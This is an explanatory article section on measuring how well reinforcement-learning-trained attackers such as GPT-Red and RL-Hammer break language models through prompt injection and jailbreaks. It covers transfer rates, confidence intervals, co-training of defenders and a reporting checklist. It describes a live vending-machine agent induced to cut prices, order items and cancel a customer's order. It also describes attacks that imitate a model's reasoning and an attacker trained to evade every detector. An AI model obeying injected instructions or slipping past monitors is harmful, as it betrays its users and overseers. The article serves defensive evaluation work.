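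A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, but only if the scorer was right and the attacker had no powers that a real adversary would lack. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker, GPT-Red, edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and gave no reward for attacks that broke such limits. Their attackers still found ambiguous rules to exploit. One such attack exposed a problem with the rule more than with the model. The target had instructions not to output Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code would count as a violation.

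The most convincing successes are those against the live system. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. These three successes show that the agent is vulnerable, even without an estimate of how often such attacks succeed.

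### Why an attacker can fail against a weak target

A failed run may mean that the target is robust, but it may also mean that the attacker was weak, had too few queries or collapsed during training. An attacker trained with plain GRPO almost never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B, while one trained with a better recipe succeeded 98 percent of the time. Padmakumar and colleagues found that adding a reward for variety made some runs collapse and produce very poor attackers. For some of their goals, the trained and untrained attackers both scored zero because the model that prepared the attacker's prompts had changed the goal so much that the detector was checking for something else.

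An attacker can also fail because it never trained against part of the system. Wen and colleagues tested four detectors on attacks that all worked on the model alone. One detector, GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge, flagged 85 percent of them. An application that blocked everything this judge flagged would let at most 15 percent succeed, and would appear well protected. But when Wen and colleagues trained a new attacker with an added reward for getting past the judge, it succeeded 97 percent of the time and none of the four detectors flagged any of its attacks.

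A tester can rule out some of these explanations by running the same training against a target with a known weakness. If the attacker fails there too, its failure on the real target is uninformative. Repeating the training with different random seeds also helps. If a recipe finds a weakness in half of its runs, five independent runs will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time.

### How precise is 72 percent?

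RL-Hammer succeeded against GPT-5 in 72 of 100 test cases. If the cases are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is approximately

$$0.72 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{100}} = 0.72 \pm 0.088$$

or 63 to 81 percent. In the text of their paper, Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reached at least 80 percent on every target they evaluated. Their results table has 72 percent for GPT-5 and 77 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. The true rates could be slightly above 80 percent, but the measured ones are not.

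The interval is probably too narrow, because the test cases are not fully independent. InjecAgent has only 62 malicious instructions, so some of the 100 cases must share an instruction. If success depended only on the instruction, the margin of error would be at least 11 points instead of 9.

The calculation also treats the attacker as fixed. Training with another seed could produce an attacker with a different strategy and success rate, and more test cases would not reveal that. The spread across seeds can be large. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, one version of co-training started the attacker without any earlier practice. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the resulting defenders 32.1 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points across three seeds.

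The success rate depends even more on the choice of test. RL-Hammer succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83 percent of the time on InjecAgent and 26 percent on AgentDojo, where the agent has many more tools. Even when the user gave the AgentDojo instructions directly, the model carried out only 40 percent of them.

### How unevenly attacks transfer

Wen and colleagues also tested each attacker on models it hadn't trained against. Every attacker in the table trained on Llama-3.1-8B as the easy target, plus whatever the first column lists. The figures are success rates in percent:

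| Other training targets | Meta-SecAlign-70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 99 | 36 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 0 | 38 | 56 | 98 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 92 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 63 | 6 | 17 | 18 | 63 | 29 | 72 |
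| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 10 | 10 | 92 | 63 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 83 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45 | 8 | 77 | 24 | 26 | 2 | 0 |

The GPT-5 column shows most clearly that failed attacks don't prove a target is robust. Seven of the eight attackers made a combined 700 attempts on GPT-5 and succeeded once. A tester with only those seven would have concluded that the model was almost immune, but the eighth attacker, which was trained against GPT-5, succeeded 72 percent of the time.

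Across the six hosted models, attackers' success rates averaged 86 percent against the model they had trained on and 14 percent against the others. Half of the transfer rates were 7 percent or lower. Attacks didn't always transfer between models from the same developer. Those learned on GPT-5-mini never worked on GPT-5, while those learned on Meta-SecAlign-8B worked almost every time on the 70-billion-parameter version.

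Transfer looks much better in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. A 14-billion-parameter attacker was trained against GPT-4.1, then tested on Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, three small open models not used in its training. With up to five messages, it succeeded on 82 to 93 percent of goals, depending on the model and benchmark. With one message, it succeeded on 61 to 78 percent.

These results are compatible with Wen and colleagues' table because the tests differ. Jailbreaks don't require one exact tool call, and an attacker that reads the target's replies can adapt to a new target during the conversation. The new targets were also probably weaker than GPT-4.1. Even before training, the same attacker model succeeded on 60 percent of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1 with up to five messages, so some of its success on small models may have little to do with training.

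Attacks may transfer more easily from a strong target to a weaker one than the other way round. In Wen and colleagues' results, the attacker trained against GPT-5 succeeded 63 percent of the time on GPT-4o, while the one trained against GPT-4o succeeded 1 percent of the time on GPT-5. Attacks from GPT-Red's training worked up to nearly twice as often when Wallace and colleagues replayed them on older GPT-5 models. But this is only a tendency, as the attacker trained against GPT-5-mini succeeded just 5 percent of the time on GPT-4o.

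### New goals

An attacker may also have trouble with goals it never practised. Padmakumar and colleagues trained theirs on one set of goals from garak, the security-testing tool, and tested it on others, many of them rare or absent in ordinary safety data. The table gives average success rates in percent:

| Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training | 33.9 | 85.0 |
| New goals, checkpoint with the best validation score | 20.9 | 29.4 |
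| New goals, best checkpoint that trained against Qwen3-8B | 20.9 | 37.8 |

Training raised the success rate by 51 points on familiar goals but only 8 to 17 on new ones. The drop from 85 to 29.4 percent somewhat overstates the problem, because a judge model scored the familiar goals while garak's fixed detectors scored the new ones, including those affected by the mismatch between prompt and detector. Success on some new goals peaked before training ended, and Padmakumar and colleagues suspect overfitting after the first pass through the data.

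The 29.4 percent figure is the better estimate of what a tester could expect, because its checkpoint was chosen by validation on the training goals. Choosing a checkpoint for its score on the new goals would bias that score. The new goals supplied 29,400 prompts, which would give a margin of error of only half a percentage point if the prompts were independent. But many prompts share a goal, so the number of goals limits how precisely the result can estimate the success rate on other goals.

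"Held-out" can therefore mean several things. If Wen and colleagues split InjecAgent at random, nearly every malicious instruction in the test had also appeared in training with a different user request. Their 72 percent success rate would then measure performance on new combinations of instruction and request. That would still show a real weakness in GPT-5, but it wouldn't show how well the attacker would do with a new malicious instruction.

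### What freezing the target buys and costs

Because a frozen target doesn't change, a rise in the success rate against it from 20 to 60 percent means the attacker has improved. In co-training, where the target is also trained, a steady rate of 40 percent could mean that both models improved or that neither did. Wallace and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by saving both models at intervals and testing the saved attackers against earlier and later defenders. Each saved defender was frozen, so different attackers' success rates against it could be compared. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every defender.

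A trained attacker's success rate goes out of date as the target changes. An early version of GPT-Red found that text imitating the target's own reasoning could make the target follow the attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026) reports that these attacks worked at least 95 percent of the time on some tests of GPT-5.1 but work less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI trains attackers specifically to find exploits it can patch, so a useful result soon applies only to an older version of the system.

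After a patch, a tester can replay old attacks to check whether the patch stops them. Only further training against the patched target can show whether an attacker can find a way around the patch.

Freezing the target can also make the attacker less useful against other systems. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the target it was trained on and was more likely to settle on a few strategies. In Tava's small comparison, the attacker also narrowed its strategies earlier when the target was frozen.

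Training against several frozen targets may reduce this problem. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. These attacks didn't always work, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

### Training the defender as well

Co-training has a different purpose, which is to produce a stronger defender. Self-RedTeam, a method from 2025, uses one model for both roles and rewards it for attacking well and for resisting its own attacks. AdvGame and AdvGRPO train two separate models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compares defenders built from Qwen2.5-7B by the rate at which each benchmark's prompts get harmful replies, in percent:

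| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

The AdvGRPO defender trained against the larger attacker did better on all four benchmarks, so training against a stronger attacker seems to help. When both models started from scratch, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The figures for the two rival methods come from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little.

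More importantly, these benchmarks use fixed collections of prompts, so they can't measure how well the defender, once its training is finished, would resist an attacker trained against it.

CHASE illustrates the difference. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained their defender only on attacks from their own attacker, then tested it with PAIR, a method in which a language model reads each refusal and rewrites its prompt. None of the stored PAIR attacks from a public benchmark worked. When PAIR could respond to the defender's refusals, its average harm score fell by only 20 to 28 percent. The two tests used different judges, so the gap isn't exact, but adapting to the defender clearly helped.

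The average harm score fell by 43.2 percent across five attack methods absent from the defender's training, including PAIR. Handwritten role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8 percent of the time, and translated attacks on one benchmark became slightly more harmful. The defender refused none of 100 harmless requests, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50. An assistant may be harder to misuse simply because it is less capable, so attack success rates should be reported with a measure of the defender's usefulness.

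A developer can combine both approaches by co-training the defender, freezing the finished version, and then training a new attacker against it from scratch. The new attacker should preferably start from a different model than the earlier attacker did, so that it doesn't favor the same attacks the defender has learned to resist.

### GPT-Red and the 0.05 percent

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example of co-training. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios from an indirect prompt-injection competition, compared with 13 percent for human testers. GPT-Red had not been trained on those scenarios.

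Repeated queries account for part of that success. Without special training as an attacker, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when it could test and revise its attacks. The human success rate also depends on how one counts, since the entrants in *The Attacker Moves Second* together broke every scenario used to compare them with search. Wallace and colleagues note that their result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tried.

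OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack is part of the conversation itself. That is real progress against a strong attacker, but other tests of GPT-5.6 gave quite different results:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
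| Human-written attacks from the competition | 0%, after correcting one scoring error |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain held out from training | 11% to almost 50% |

The test in the last row is deliberately hard, because it includes the half of GPT-Red's attacks that had worked best, while GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half. Some failures also come from errors in labels and scoring. Even so, the model's failure rate varies by a factor of hundreds depending on the attacker and the method.

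The 0.05 percent success rate is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would fare against other attackers, because GPT-5.6 was trained against this one. A model can learn to recognise one attacker's habits without becoming equally resistant to different strategies. GPT-Red had also finished training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6, so its weights were never updated against the new model. It could revise individual attacks, but the result is otherwise closer to a transfer test. Such a test can be misleading, since GPT-5 resisted nearly every attack until Wen and colleagues trained an attacker against it.

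The attacker's success rate is also an average over attempts. At a rate of 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, an adversary who made 2,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios, attacks succeed less often than average for most goals and much more often for a few.

### Recent system cards

Developers also publish results for adaptive attackers, which change their attacks in response to the target. These attackers may be models trained by reinforcement learning, untrained models with a good search procedure, or people. An Anthropic system card from June 2026 has separate sections on external red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

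Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive prompt injections in coding had a success rate of 0.41 percent against Fable 5 and 2.09 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Readers need to know whether these are percentages of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41 percent of attempts succeed and all scenarios are equally hard, 200 independent attempts would break 56 percent of scenarios. If 0.41 percent is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the model is far more robust.

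By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it included. Such comparisons help customers decide whether to upgrade, but they are fair only if the attacker had the same opportunity to adapt to both models. An attacker developed against the old version will tend to make the new one look better.

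### A checklist for reading or publishing a result

A trained attacker can be misused, so a tester has to decide what to release as well as what to report. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. Keeping the weights private may not prevent misuse, though. Wen and colleagues point out that when an attacker's prompts share a fixed opening and closing, anyone can add those sentences to a new goal without using the attacker. A few published examples could then reveal most of what the attacker learned.

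The reader of a result needs the following information:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target version | The model's name and date, its instructions, filters and tools, the access route, and any change during training or testing |
| Access | What the attacker could edit, and what it received after each attempt: a success flag, full replies, reasoning or token probabilities |
| Budget | All queries used for training, tuning and testing, including abandoned runs and calls to helper models |
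| Attempts | The number of tries per goal, and whether the percentage counts attempts or goals |
| Held-out goals | Whether the test used new combinations, new instructions or new kinds of goal, and how the tester chose the checkpoint |
| Seeds | The result of every run, including collapsed ones, with confidence intervals and, after a failure, the same recipe's result on a weak target |
| Scorer audit | How often people disagreed with the scorer, on samples of both successes and failures |
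| Variety | How many distinct strategies the successes contain, according to someone who has read a sample of them |
| Containment | Who can use the attacker's weights and stored attacks, and whether the target's developer has received the findings |
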